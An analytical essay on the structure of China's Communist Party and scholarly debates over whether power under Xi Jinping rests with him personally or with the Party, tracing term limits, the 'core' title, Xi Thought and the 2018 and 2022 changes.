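# Xi Jinping or the Communist Party: who would control China's AI

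## How China's ruling Party is organised

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. If artificial intelligence (AI) greatly strengthens China's rulers, the added power could go to Xi himself or to the Party as an organisation. That depends on who in the Party can make decisions and appoint or remove officials, so this section begins with the Party's offices and rules.

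The Party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, about 7% of the population, according to *CPC membership grows to over 101 million* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. They belong to more than 5.43 million primary-level organisations. The Party's current constitution (Communist Party of China, 2023) requires any village, firm, school, research institute or army company with three or more full members to form one. The Party is organised under "democratic centralism". Members elect committees, the minority defers to the majority, lower bodies defer to higher ones, and everybody defers to the National Congress and the Central Committee. A lower body that thinks an order unsuitable may ask its superiors to change it. If they refuse, it must carry out the order without objecting publicly.

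### From the congress to the general secretary

The National Congress is formally the Party's highest body. It meets every five years to hear reports, amend the Party constitution, and elect the Central Committee and the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates members. In practice it sits for about a week and approves what others have prepared. The last one ran from 16 to 22 October 2022 (Brødsgaard, *The 20th Congress of the CCP*). On the closing day, the delegates unanimously adopted constitutional changes that the outgoing Central Committee had proposed (Xinhua, *Full text of resolution on Party Constitution amendment*, 2022). The outgoing Central Committee also sets the number of delegates and the procedure for electing them, so it has a large influence on the congress that elects its successor. The next congress is due in the second half of 2027.

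The 2022 congress elected 376 people to the Central Committee (ABC Color, *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi*, 2026). Of these, 205 were full members and the rest were alternates, who move up when seats fall vacant. Under the constitution, only the Central Committee may decide major national policies. It also elects the Politburo, the Politburo Standing Committee and the general secretary, and chooses the members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Political scientists call the people with a formal say in choosing a leader the "selectorate". In China, these are the full members of the Central Committee.

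The Central Committee must hold a full meeting, or plenum, at least once a year. The plenum of 26 to 29 October 2026 followed typical procedure. According to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Politburo presided, Xi reported on its work, the Central Committee "fully affirmed" that work, and the Committee adopted a draft resolution on Party discipline after Xi explained it. Formally, the constitution obliges the Politburo to report to the plenum and accept its supervision, but the communiqué records unanimous agreement. Attendance was less typical, with 162 full members and 117 alternates present, well short of the number elected in 2022. Purges account for much of the gap.

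The Politburo normally has about 25 members, including ministers, Party secretaries of the most important provinces and cities, and at least one general. Seven of them, all men, currently form the Standing Committee and divide the top jobs among themselves: one is premier, one chairs the legislature, and one heads the discipline commission. Between plenums, which take up only a few days a year, these two bodies exercise the Central Committee's powers, so they make nearly all of its decisions.

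The Party constitution gives the general secretary few powers. He must be a member of the Standing Committee, he convenes its meetings and those of the Politburo, and he presides over the Secretariat, which does their staff work. Major issues must go to a vote, and no member, "whatever his or her position", may decide one alone. The constitution also prohibits personality cults, yet it obliges every member to uphold Xi's "core position" in the Party. "Core" is the title for a leader whose authority stands above that of his colleagues, which is in tension with the rule that no leader may place himself above his organisation.

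A general secretary's power in practice depends on appointments. According to *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (Fewsmith, 2021), a new general secretary is weak without allies in the General Office, the Organization Department (which handles personnel), the Propaganda Department, the commission that oversees the police and courts, the two security ministries, the Secretariat and the military commission. Hu Yaobang, general secretary in the 1980s, could not control the Propaganda Department, which was run by a protégé of one of Mao Zedong's former secretaries. Zhao Ziyang, then premier, could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, the most important economic agency of the time.

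### The state, the army and the central commissions

China has separate state institutions: a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council) under a premier, a president, and courts. The Party controls them mainly by deciding who runs them. The general secretary is normally also president, and other senior leaders hold both Party and state posts. Ministries and other state bodies contain "leading Party members groups", which the Party constitution exempts from its usual election requirement. Party authorities also appoint the judges.

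The Party's link to the army is direct. The constitution asserts the Party's "absolute leadership" over the People's Liberation Army, and the Central Military Commission is a Party body. Under its rules, unlike those of the other committees described so far, the chairman "assumes overall responsibility" for its work, so Xi, who holds that post, does not need a majority. The commission had seven members in 2022, but by October 2026 investigations had left only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The plenum that month put Zhang on the Politburo but announced nobody for the empty seats, as ABC Color reported.

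The Party constitution's chapter on central organisations does not mention central commissions. Each commission coordinates one field of policy, such as finance, foreign affairs or cyberspace, across all the ministries involved. Ministries of equal rank cannot give each other orders, so a policy that involves several of them needs someone senior to them all, and the commission's chair fills that role. Many commissions used to be "leading small groups", which date back to at least 1980, when Zhao Ziyang headed one for finance and the economy.

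These groups have become much more important under Xi. In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, Shirk (2018), a former American diplomat who studies Chinese politics, counted eight that he chaired. One was the group on "comprehensively deepening reform", where three other Standing Committee members were his deputies. It usually met every month and issued specific policies on a wide range of matters, including the economy. Shirk described it as a more powerful shadow of the State Council. The Party constitution's chapter on central organisations fixes no membership, term or voting rule for such groups, so their power probably depends more on who chairs them than the Politburo's does.

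### Why Deng wanted collective leadership

Mao led the Party until he died in 1976. His Great Leap Forward (1958–62), a rush to industrialise and collectivise, ended in famine. His Cultural Revolution (1966–76) turned students, radicals and at times the army against the Party's own officials. Mao twice purged Deng Xiaoping, an old comrade-in-arms. By 1980 Deng was the Party's most powerful leader, and on 18 August he told an enlarged meeting of the Politburo what he thought had gone wrong. The Politburo endorsed the speech at the end of the month.

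The occasion was a reshuffle in which Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, was to hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, and Deng and four other veterans were to resign as vice-premiers. The Standing Committee had discussed the changes repeatedly, and the Central Committee would now submit them to the legislature "for discussion and decision". The Party ordinarily fills state offices this way.

Deng's main complaint in *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (1980) was the over-concentration of power. He argued that Party committees had taken all power in the name of strengthening centralised leadership. Within the committees, a few secretaries, above all the first secretary, came to "direct and decide everything", so the leadership of the Party became the leadership of one person. This left lower officials with nothing to decide and the few at the top with far too much,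 which led to mistakes. Deng thought collective leadership had worked reasonably well until the mid-1950s but had decayed from 1958, as hasty decisions by one or a few people replaced discussion and committees seldom voted.

He also attacked life tenure, which he blamed partly on "feudal" habits and partly on the lack of rules for retiring or dismissing officials. He told the meeting that no leading official should hold any office indefinitely.

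In the speech, Deng did not excuse Mao, but he held that defects in the system mattered more than the faults of any leader. He argued that sound institutions restrain bad people, while unsound ones can hamper good people or push them the wrong way. He cited Mao's remark that Stalin's abuses could not have happened in Britain, France or the United States, and observed that Mao had still not repaired China's own system. The argument was also politically convenient, because it let the Party drop Mao's way of ruling while keeping him as its founding hero, whose contributions Deng ranked above his errors.

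Deng listed six reforms. The state constitution would include safeguards against concentrated power. A new advisory commission would take in veteran leaders so that younger people could fill executive posts. The State Council and local governments would decide government matters without directives from Party committees. Managers would run factories, and staff congresses in each enterprise would discuss major questions. Party committees would decide important matters by majority, with the secretary "entitled only to his single vote".

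Deng did not want a separation of powers, and the speech presents all these changes as ways to strengthen Party leadership. In September 1986 Deng (1986) told economic officials that the existing structure had the advantage of quick decisions, and that too much emphasis on checks and balances might cause trouble. He also had a rival to defeat. At about the time of the speech he told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that it was "feudal" for a leader to name his own successor, a remark Fewsmith reads as aimed first of all at Hua. Still, the diagnosis was serious, and it came from people who had suffered under the system it described.

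### Terms, retirement and the handovers of 2002 and 2012

Over the next three decades the leadership made parts of this programme routine. Party congresses had met irregularly under Mao, but since 1977 they have met every five years, even after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Central Committee, the Politburo and the Standing Committee began to meet regularly, and the Party delegated more of the economy to the State Council. Rapid promotions like those of the Cultural Revolution largely gave way to promotion one rank at a time.

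Written rules limited how long most officials could serve. According to Shirk, a term lasted five years, and an official could serve no more than two terms in the same post and no more than three at the same rank. Age limits also applied. Members of the Central Committee retired at 65, with a few exceptions, and nobody joined it after 63. The leadership set an age limit of 70 for the Politburo in 1997 and lowered it to 68 in 2002.

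Retirement ages and term limits for the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the general secretary were set by custom, not by any document. The state constitution limited the president to two terms until the legislature removed that limit in 2018. Because one man normally held the top Party, state and military offices together, many observers expected the presidential limit to determine when he left all three.

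The first handover went from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao. Jiang had become general secretary in 1989, when Party veterans brought him in from Shanghai to replace Zhao Ziyang, who had lost the post over that year's protests. Deng himself chose Hu to succeed Jiang. In 1992 Hu ran the group that vetted candidates for the Central Committee, then joined the Standing Committee at 49 as its youngest member. In 1997 Qiao Shi, a senior leader whom Jiang was pushing into retirement, told high-level Party members that Deng had designated Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved. Fewsmith thinks this disclosure left Jiang no way to avoid Hu's succession, though Jiang would probably have preferred his own aide Zeng Qinghong.

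Jiang gave up the post of general secretary in 2002 and the presidency in 2003, but stayed head of the military commission until 2004. Before he left the Party post, he helped enlarge the Standing Committee from seven seats to nine and put two more of his protégés on it. Even so, according to Shirk, he was the first ruler of a communist country to leave office other than by death or a coup. Fewsmith is more sceptical about what the succession proved, but accepts that it was the most orderly in modern Chinese history, excluding Taiwan.

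The second handover, from Hu Jintao to Xi, was cleaner. In 2007 the Central Committee held its first straw poll on who should rise to the top, and it held another in 2012. Leaders kept the results secret and treated them as advice. A group of serving and retired leaders settled the final list, and outsiders don't know exactly who was in it. Xi reportedly beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll, and he joined the Standing Committee that year. In 2010 he became a vice-chairman of the military commission, the usual training post for an heir halfway through the incumbent's second term. After ten years as general secretary, Hu handed him the Party and military posts together in November 2012 and the presidency the following March.

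In 2012, the practice was for a leader to serve two five-year terms, starting with colleagues he had not chosen and bringing in more of his own people during the second, and then to hand over on schedule to an heir picked years in advance. Before Xi took over, the political scientist Milan Svolik, whom Fewsmith quotes, wrote that Xi would be expected to serve no more than two terms. Xi is now in his third, and the 2027 congress will decide whether he gets a fourth.

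## Is Xi's China a personalist dictatorship?

Political scientists call a regime personalist when the leader no longer has to bargain with his colleagues over policy and jobs. Xi's third term ended the custom that a general secretary leaves after ten years, but a leader can stay in office for decades and still have to bargain.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, define personalism as the dominance of politics by a single individual who has disproportionate influence on policy, often at the expense of rules and institutions. Their examples include Muammar Qaddafi in Libya and Idi Amin in Uganda. Personalism concerns the leader's relations with the people around him, so a regime can be very repressive without being personalist. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, a working paper on economic growth, found that the degree of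 personalism in a dictatorship was distinct from how authoritarian it was.

### Ten questions about a dictator

Outsiders cannot watch a dictator argue with his Politburo, so Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, three American political scientists, collect visible signs of his power, such as who appoints generals and whether purged officers get a fair trial. Most of these signs concern the ruling party and the security forces, the two organisations most likely to restrain a leader. *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018) uses their data on all dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 to build a "Personalism Index" from the answers to ten questions. The table simplifies the ten questions and gives the article's answers for North Korea. The answers for Xi are an informal reading of the evidence, not a published score.

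| Question | North Korea | China under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Do new leaders come from the old leader's family? | Yes, from 1995 | No |
| Does high office depend on loyalty to the leader? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the leader control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Yes, after 1956 | Largely |
| Is the party a rubber stamp? | Yes, by 1968 | Disputed |
| Did the leader create a new ruling party? | No | No |
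| Does the leader rule by plebiscite? | No | No |
| Does the leader control senior military promotions? | Yes, from the start | Probably |
| Has the leader jailed or killed senior officers without a fair trial? | Yes, from 1950 | Probably |
| Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? | Yes, from 1956 | Largely |
| Has the leader created his own paramilitary force? | No | No |

The Xi column rests mainly on a 2018 assessment by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright for Good Authority, a political science site, written just after China dropped the presidential term limit. They judged that access to high office depended on personal loyalty to Xi and that he largely controlled appointments to the Party's executive committee and the security apparatus. The two "probably" entries draw on Cheng Li, a scholar of China's elite, who reported in Brookings' *Governance* (2016) that Xi's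 military reform was opening the way for young officers whom many regarded as his protégés or new loyalists. Xi had also sent Guo Boxiong, a former vice-chairman of the military commission, to jail. Coders might well doubt that Guo's trial was fair, since the Party controls the courts.

In a 2018 article, Frantz and her co-authors concluded that Xi had "not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship" but was moving closer. They thought he had not crossed it because he had risen through an existing party, competence still counted for promotion, and he had no force loyal to him alone, like Vladimir Putin's National Guard in Russia. The last reason seems weak, because by the article's coding North Korea's leader never created such a force either.

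The article combines the ten answers using principal components analysis, which weights them so that one score captures as much as possible of the variation between regimes. The answers that track this score most closely are those on loyalty and high office, the executive committee, the rubber-stamp party and the security apparatus. On the 2018 assessment Xi largely meets three of these four criteria, so a score for him would depend heavily on whether the Party's leading bodies can still refuse him anything.

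These scores have no natural unit and make sense only in comparison. North Korea's score climbed through the 1950s and 1960s and stayed high. Vietnam's was low except in the decade before its leader Lê Duẩn died in 1986, and even then it reached only the average for the world's dictatorships. Under Mao, China's score rose sharply during the Cultural Revolution and peaked far above that average. According to the article, it fell in the early 1970s, as the Party reasserted itself, and again after Mao's death. The first fall is hard to reconcile with the coding rule that once an answer turns to "yes", it stays "yes" for the rest of that leader's time in power. Under this rule, one early purge also counts as much as a purge every year.

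The data end in 2010, two years before Xi took over, so the index has no score for him. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures of personalism, but their data also generally end in 2010. Their claim that Xi and Putin have removed institutional checks to rule by personal influence and decree is therefore an expert judgement. Comparisons with Russia, which the North Korea article leaves out, are also expert judgements. In 2018 Frantz and her co-authors considered Putin the more typical personalist because he headed no party, was running for president as an independent, and kept his supporters loyal through money and personal ties. Blattman and colleagues agree that Russia was never as institutionalised as China, but think both countries have moved in the same direction. Researchers cited in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* already put China in the same class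 as Russia and North Korea.

One published measure that covers Xi's time is the Person of the Leader Index from V-Dem, a research project that scores political systems. It measures how far a country presents its leader as having extraordinary abilities. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja, 2022) reports that the index was very high for Mao in the 1950s, dropped substantially, and came near Mao's level again in 2017. But the way a country portrays its leader is a poor guide to how much power he has. Frantz and colleagues used a similar V-Dem item in their index for democracies, where it distinguished personalist leaders from others much less sharply than the length of a leader's career in his party did (0.63 versus 2.52 on the statistic for this).

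Whether China is a personalist dictatorship also depends on how scholars define the term. Blattman and colleagues call a regime personalist when power rests with one ruler "or small elite", which could include the seven-member Standing Committee. Frantz and her co-authors, in the 2018 piece, described personalist dictators as not committed to an ideology, which doesn't fit Xi, who has made Xi Jinping Thought compulsory study. The classification matters for economic growth. Between 1961 and 2010 personalist autocracies grew by 1.37% a year on average, against 2.31% for institutionalised autocracies and 2.4% for democracies, and Blattman and colleagues found a similar gap after controlling for other differences.

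Xi's power and the Party's power can also be measured separately, rather than as opposite ends of one scale. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* uses dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate dimensions, each of which changes over time. By these measures, a regime could have both a dominant party and a dominant leader. China specialists disagree about whether China has both, and about how its current system came about.

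### Rules that held until Xi broke them

When Xi took over, many scholars believed that China's elite politics had become institutionalised, meaning that accepted rules on choosing, limiting and replacing leaders bound even leaders who found them inconvenient. Andrew Nathan had made this case in 2003, in the article that coined the phrase "authoritarian resilience". He started from Hu Jintao's succession, which the Party had arranged years ahead and carried out smoothly. According to Fewsmith, Nathan pointed to four developments: norms increasingly governed succession, merit counted for more and faction for less, officials specialised by function, and wider channels for political participation gave the regime more legitimacy.

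Two other scholars extended the argument from succession to everyday government. Alice Miller held that since the start of the Deng era the Party had deliberately built up regular decision-making procedures, which pushed rival leaders towards consensus. Cheng Li explained why rivals would accept this. In his "one party, two coalitions" model, one camp formed around Jiang Zemin and later Xi and included many children of revolutionary families. The other formed around Hu and Li Keqiang and included officials who had risen through the Communist Youth League. Neither could govern without the other, so they divided the posts. Cheng Li rejected the phrase "authoritarian resilience" because he thought the Party had survived by continually changing its institutions, but he agreed that the changes were real.

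The last step in the argument is that Xi ended the regular handovers of power, which Shirk regards as the most important source of the regime's resilience. She thinks the rules on handovers failed partly because those for the top leader were unwritten. Hu's advisers had hoped he would put a two-term limit for the general secretary into the Party constitution, but he never did. Retired leaders had also acted as an informal check, but by 2018 Jiang was 91 and Hu kept out of Xi's way. Shirk concludes that autocracies move back and forth between personal and collective rule.

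Milan Svolik's forecast, made while Xi was still heir apparent, shows how much people trusted these rules. Svolik expected Xi to leave after two terms and to be accountable to Party institutions that "carefully balance two major political coalitions", as well as regional and organisational interests. Xi stayed for a third term, and Fewsmith argues that he also destroyed the system of factions. Members of the Party elite may well have expected the same as Svolik, but a widely shared expectation was not enough to stop a leader who wanted to stay. This does not prove that the rules never had any effect.

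Li was more cautious than Svolik and in some ways more informative, because he was writing in 2016, when Xi was already in power. Xi held twelve top posts by then, but Li pointed out that Xi had no war record like Mao's or Deng's and had served only one term on the Standing Committee before taking over. Six of the committee's seven members in 2016 belonged to the Jiang–Xi camp, and Li thought this majority explained Xi's early successes better than Xi's personal authority did. Five of the six were due to retire in 2017, and Li expected the other camp to gain seats then. He thought the Party might be starting to rotate power between factions.

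Xi did not fill the new Standing Committee with his own people in 2017. Shirk counted two members linked to Hu and two from Jiang's Shanghai network. However, nine of the fifteen new Politburo members were Xi's family friends or former colleagues, and nobody was in training to succeed him. Li had treated the division of posts as a stable arrangement, but it was breaking down within a year of his book's publication.

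Shirk's own evidence weakens this account. Jiang introduced the Politburo's age limit to get rid of Qiao Shi, and exempted himself although he was already over it. The leadership later lowered the limit to force out the popular Li Ruihuan. If powerful leaders made the rules to remove rivals, it's less surprising that a more powerful leader ignored them.

### Balances that looked like rules

Fewsmith thinks Xi had no working institution to break. He defines institutionalisation in elite politics strictly, as widely accepted rules that are hard to change and that settle how leaders are chosen and promoted, so that nobody has to win a dangerous power struggle to get the job. Such rules need an enforcer outside the contest, such as a court. China has none, because every body that might enforce a rule against the general secretary is part of the Party he leads.

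In his view, China had norms and balances. Norms are habits that leaders can easily bend. Balances are informal divisions of power among leaders who can't get rid of each other, and they change when someone dies or falls from power. In the 1980s Deng pushed for reform while Chen Yun, who had joined the Party's top bodies before him, spoke for more conservative veterans. Each had allies in posts that the other wanted to control. This balance restrained Deng, but it was not a rule, and it collapsed in the crisis of 1989.

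The next premise is that every leader tries to place his followers in key posts, because a general secretary is weak without allies there. Jiang's early years illustrate this weakness. After Jiang was suddenly promoted in 1989, Premier Li Peng reportedly refused at first to give him office space. Two brothers who dominated the army, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, froze him out until Deng purged them after the 1992 congress. People's Daily did not announce that power had passed to Jiang's generation until 1994, as the veterans died or weakened.

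On this reading, Hu's succession, which is Nathan's best evidence, was Deng's personal decision, and no procedure required Jiang to accept it. Xi, in this view, tried to accumulate personal power like each leader before him, but succeeded far better because he removed the people in his way. Fewsmith calls Xi's rise "more akin to a coup d'état" than to a regular transfer of office.

This explains a lot, but the standard may be too demanding. Hardly any one-party state has an independent body to enforce its rules, yet some have replaced their leaders regularly for decades. Blattman and colleagues count Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party as an institutionalised autocracy, and its presidents left after a single six-year term. If a regime must have third-party enforcement to count as institutionalised, Mexico and Hu's China would fail along with Amin's Uganda, and the term would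 no longer separate regimes that behave very differently. Fewsmith says that Xi's personalisation of power goes far beyond that of his recent predecessors, so he too needs some way to describe what has changed.

### A stronger leader of a stronger Party

Other scholars object to the choice between Xi and the Party. Since the 1980s, Western scholars had described China's system as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries and provinces bargained over every policy and lower officials could delay orders or hide information. In *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, a review of four books, Perry (2024) argues that Xi wants to replace this with what she calls "fused authoritarianism", in which a leader with an infallible doctrine commands a disciplined and reunited Party.

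The argument begins with the state of the Party in 2012, when corruption was widespread and senior figures ran their own domains. Xi responded by rebuilding the organisation. He created or expanded central commissions to cut through bureaucratic bargaining, and he had punished more than four million officials by 2024. Minxin Pei describes how Xi also extended the Party committees that oversee police and courts from the counties down to the townships.

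The same measures also raised Xi's own position. He chairs many of the commissions, the purges removed his rivals, and the doctrine that members must study is named after him. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, whose book Perry reviews, describe the strength of the Party and of its core as "two sides of the same coin". They think Xi's Thought leaves no distinction between the interests of the Party and those of its leader. Kou (2024), in *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping’s rule*, likewise describes a strong state with a strongman at its head. Czin (2025), in *Burying Deng*, thinks Xi has bent or broken post-Mao norms one by one, but has renovated the system for the sake of control rather than carried out a revolution.

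Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "strong". Tsang and Cheung mean a party that reaches into every village and firm and whose members obey orders, and they also say that Xi has replaced collective deliberation in the Standing Committee with his own decisions. When Fewsmith says that institutions are weak, he means that the Party's committees can't refuse the leader. Both can be right, and if they are, China is personalist by the usual definition even though its Party has become more powerful.

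The claim about obedience is open to doubt. Dali Yang, whose study of the COVID-19 outbreak is also in Perry's review, finds that Wuhan officials silenced doctors, and that the head of the national disease-control centre learned of the new virus from social media. Yang blames long-standing bargaining between bureaucracies, which had survived Xi's reforms. Yet the Party then kept more than ten million people in lockdown for 76 days. It seems to have become very good at getting orders carried out, while remaining bad at passing unwelcome news up to its leaders.

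### Mao, Hu and Xi as test cases

In May 1966 Mao set up a Central Leading Group for the Cultural Revolution, which pushed aside the Standing Committee, and that year he also removed Liu Shaoqi, his expected successor. The episode is consistent with Nathan and Shirk's view, since they date the rules from after Mao's death. It fits Fewsmith's view better, because Mao's colleagues regained some power before Deng had made any rules. According to *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, the 1973 congress restored several vice-chairmen, which ended Mao's power to name a successor alone. After he died, Politburo members arrested his wife and her allies.

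Mao is the hardest case for the view that personal and Party power grow together, because he increased his own power by wrecking the Party's organisation. Tsang and Cheung can reply that Xi has combined Mao's strongman rule with the Party discipline of Liu Shaoqi, whom Mao purged. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that Xi chose this combination and the system did not require it, so he or a successor could choose differently.

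Hu Jintao took office and retired on schedule, as Nathan's argument predicts, but he lacked control over the appointments that a general secretary needs. Jiang was still the core, and Hu never managed to make his own followers vice-chairmen of the military commission, as Fewsmith notes. At least three of the seven members of the 2012 Standing Committee came from Jiang's network, ten years after Jiang had stepped down as general secretary. Hu's punctual retirement is weak evidence that the rules had force, because he was probably not strong enough to break them. Advocates of fusion can also cite this case, because the Party's grip on its own officials was weak when its leader was weak.

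Xi is a harder test for all three accounts. At the 2017 congress he kept the retirement age of 68, even though it meant losing his ally Wang Qishan, and followed the custom of filling the Standing Committee with the most senior Politburo members. Shirk suggests he may have wanted to guard against a backlash from other leaders. Xi dropped only the customs that would have ended his own rule, which is roughly what Fewsmith would predict for unenforced norms.

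Yet Fewsmith also says that a leader who excludes everybody outside his circle is likely to provoke damaging struggles within the Party. Xi has excluded many people and remained in office, though there may be struggles that outsiders can't see. Frantz and her co-authors offered another possible explanation on Good Authority: many in the Party wanted a powerful figure in 2012 to repair its reputation after Hu. That would help explain why so many members accepted Xi's rise, and it fits the idea that he and the Party gained together, at least at first.

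Evidence about policy suggests that Xi himself, rather than the Party, sets priorities. Lim (2025), in *What Xi Jinping’s Speeches Tell about His Policy Agenda*, reports from an analysis of Xi's speeches and activities that top-level attention narrowed to fewer matters between his first and second terms and moved closer to his personal agenda. If the Party set the leader's priorities, they would probably have changed less under the same leader. But speeches show what Xi emphasises, and other leaders may still decide much that he doesn't talk about.

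### What would tell the accounts apart

Xi has both the posts and the power, so we can't tell from his present rule whether the power comes from the posts or from him. Under two earlier leaders, Deng and Hu, power depended more on the man than on the office. From 1989 until his death in 1997, Deng's only leadership position was honorary chairman of the China Bridge Association, a body for the card game, yet Brookings' chapter describes him as the real boss for most of that time. Hu held all the top posts but often did not get his way.

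The best evidence would come from Xi handing an important post to somebody else while he is alive and well, such as the chair of a central commission or, at the 2027 congress or later, the general secretaryship. If the new holder could choose his own staff and overrule ministries, the power would belong to the Party's offices, and those who say that Xi has strengthened the institution would be right in a sense that matters for his successors. If officials kept taking the real decisions to Xi, or the commission lost its influence when he left the chair, the power would be his own.

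The disagreement between Shirk and Fewsmith would take longer to settle. If Shirk is right that China moves in cycles, the next generation of leaders should bring back fixed terms, as Deng's did after Mao. If Fewsmith is right, those terms would last only until one leader had appointed enough of his own people. The test would be whether a leader at the height of his power left all his posts on a date fixed before he took them, and then stopped choosing other people's subordinates. Neither Jiang nor Hu meets this test, because Jiang kept control of the army and his influence, and Hu had little power to give up.

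## How the limits on Xi's position were removed, 2012 to 2026

In 2012 only one written rule prevented a Chinese leader from keeping all three top posts indefinitely. It was a term limit on the state presidency, the least powerful of the three, and the legislature deleted it in 2018. The other steps that removed limits on Xi changed the Party's rules, its customs or the words its officials have to use. The wording matters because the Party can punish members who depart from it.

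### "Core" and Xi Jinping Thought, 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 a plenum adopted the phrase "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core" to describe the Central Committee. Deng had given Jiang the title of "core" in 1989 to strengthen a newcomer who had many opponents, and Hu never received it. The Party constitution attached no powers to the title, so it gave Xi neither an extra vote nor a longer term.

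Xi's standing among his colleagues changed. Shirk describes the general secretary under Hu as first among equals, with each member of the Standing Committee running his own field. The Party had intended this, and its 2007 congress presented the division of responsibilities as a way to prevent arbitrary decisions by one leader. A leader with the title of "core" stands above that division. But the title brings little by itself, since Jiang held it in the years when the army froze him out. In Xi's case it mostly acknowledged power he had already won.

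Xi also revived the Mao-era practice of making senior officials criticise themselves and pledge loyalty to the Party centre and to him as its core. Shirk thinks these rituals make it harder for other politicians to organise against him. That seems right, because an official takes a large risk by asking colleagues about resisting Xi just after pledging loyalty in front of them.

In October 2017 the Party's 19th congress wrote "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" into the Party constitution, which binds every member. The constitution also names Mao and Deng, but it includes Jiang's and Hu's contributions without their names. Xi was the first leader since Mao to have his ideas listed there under his own name while in office. This makes policy disputes more dangerous, because an official who opposes one of Xi's programmes can now be accused of opposing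 the Party's doctrine, and Xi himself can say what that doctrine means.

The same congress changed how the Party picks its leaders. Xi replaced the straw polls of 2007 and 2012 with interviews. He personally interviewed 57 senior officials, members of the Standing Committee interviewed 258 ministers, and the military commission interviewed 32 officers. Xinhua plausibly claimed that canvassing, personal ties and even bribery had spoiled the polls. But an official who gives his opinion in an interview also tells the leadership whom he supports. No written rule had required the polls, so Xi could drop them without an amendment.

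Xi did not revive Mao's title of Party chairman or abandon the Standing Committee to rule through the Secretariat, though observers thought he might.

### The presidential term limit, 2018

Article 79 of the state constitution limited the president and vice-president to two consecutive terms. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress removed that limit as part of a package of amendments. The package needed the support of two-thirds of all deputies and passed by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The Central Committee had proposed the change, and the public learned of it only two weeks before the vote.

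The presidential term limit had never applied to the general secretary or the chairman of the military commission. The Party constitution rules out life tenure for leading officials but sets no maximum number of terms. The state constitution gives the military chairman a term as long as the legislature's, also with no maximum. Xi could therefore have legally remained head of the Party and the army after 2023, with somebody else as president. Before 1989 the presidency had been little more than a title, and Deng had run the military commission without being general secretary. Many analysts expected Xi to step down in 2023 and rule from behind the scenes as Deng had, according to a 2018 Good Authority article by Frantz and her co-authors.

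The presidency mattered because one man had held all three posts since the early 1990s. Shirk explains that the Party adopted this arrangement after the Tiananmen crisis to strengthen Jiang, whereas Vietnam's Communist Party divides the top jobs among several people. A separate president would have travelled abroad as China's head of state and might have become a rival to Xi. The presidential term limit also gave the elite a public date when they could expect a new leader. Once it was removed, five years before it would have applied to Xi, ambitious officials could no longer plan on his departure.

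The official defence was that the presidency should match the two other posts, which had no two-term rule. People's Daily made this argument in a commentary that March, and denied that the amendment meant life tenure. But the same argument would have supported the two-term limit that Hu's advisers had wanted for the general secretary. The legislature also left the two-term limit on the premier in place, so Li Keqiang had to give up that post in 2023 while Xi began a third term as president.

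The package also put the Party's leadership into the first article of the state constitution and added Xi Thought to the preamble. It created the National Supervision Commission, which extended the Party's discipline campaign to everyone who works for the state, including professors, doctors and managers of state companies. That year the military commission also took sole charge of the People's Armed Police, which it had previously run jointly with the State Council. This left Xi as the only civilian with authority over the armed forces that might decide a struggle for power.

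### The Two Upholds and the 2021 resolution

The "Two Upholds" became a standard formula in 2018. The first requires members to uphold Xi's core position in the Central Committee and the whole Party, and Party authorities have insisted that it applies to no other official. The second requires members to uphold the authority of the Central Committee and its centralised, unified leadership. The Party added the formula to its disciplinary regulations in August 2018, which made violations punishable, and the 2022 congress made it a duty of every member under the Party constitution.

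The duties to uphold Xi and to uphold the Central Committee's authority conflict if Xi and the Committee disagree. The Committee elects the general secretary, so it could in principle choose somebody else. A member who voted to do so would be using the Committee's authority but breaking the duty to uphold Xi.

In November 2021 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's achievements and experience over the past century. The Party had passed only two earlier resolutions on its history. The first, in 1945, affirmed that Mao had been right and his rivals wrong. The second, in 1981, five years after Mao's death, condemned the Cultural Revolution and let Deng's generation move on. The 2021 resolution kept that verdict and devoted about half its length to the years since 2012. In its most important sentence, the Party declared that it had established Xi's core position and the guiding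 role of his Thought, and that this was of "decisive significance" for national rejuvenation. Officials soon shortened this to the "Two Establishments".

The resolution is a Central Committee decision, which Party members must accept under democratic centralism. It did not amend either constitution, and the 2022 congress did not add the Two Establishments to the Party constitution as such. The resolution mainly affects what officials can argue within the Party. Deng could tell the Politburo in 1980 that power was too concentrated because Mao was dead and the leadership was reconsidering his record. An official who said the same now would be contradicting the Central Committee's formal judgement on a leader still in office.

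### The third term and the Standing Committee of 2022

In October 2022 Xi became general secretary for a third time. He was 69, a year past the age at which Politburo members had retired since 2002. His reappointment broke two unwritten customs, the retirement age and a two-term limit for general secretaries. The legislature gave him a third term as president the following March, by 2,952 votes to none.

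The customary retirement age, which had forced out Xi's ally Wang Qishan in 2017, no longer determined who stayed and who left. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67, young enough to stay under the custom, while General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72. Hu Chunhua, once seen as a possible future leader, lost his Politburo seat at 59. The three who lost their seats all had links to the Communist Youth League, the camp that Cheng Li had expected to gain seats.

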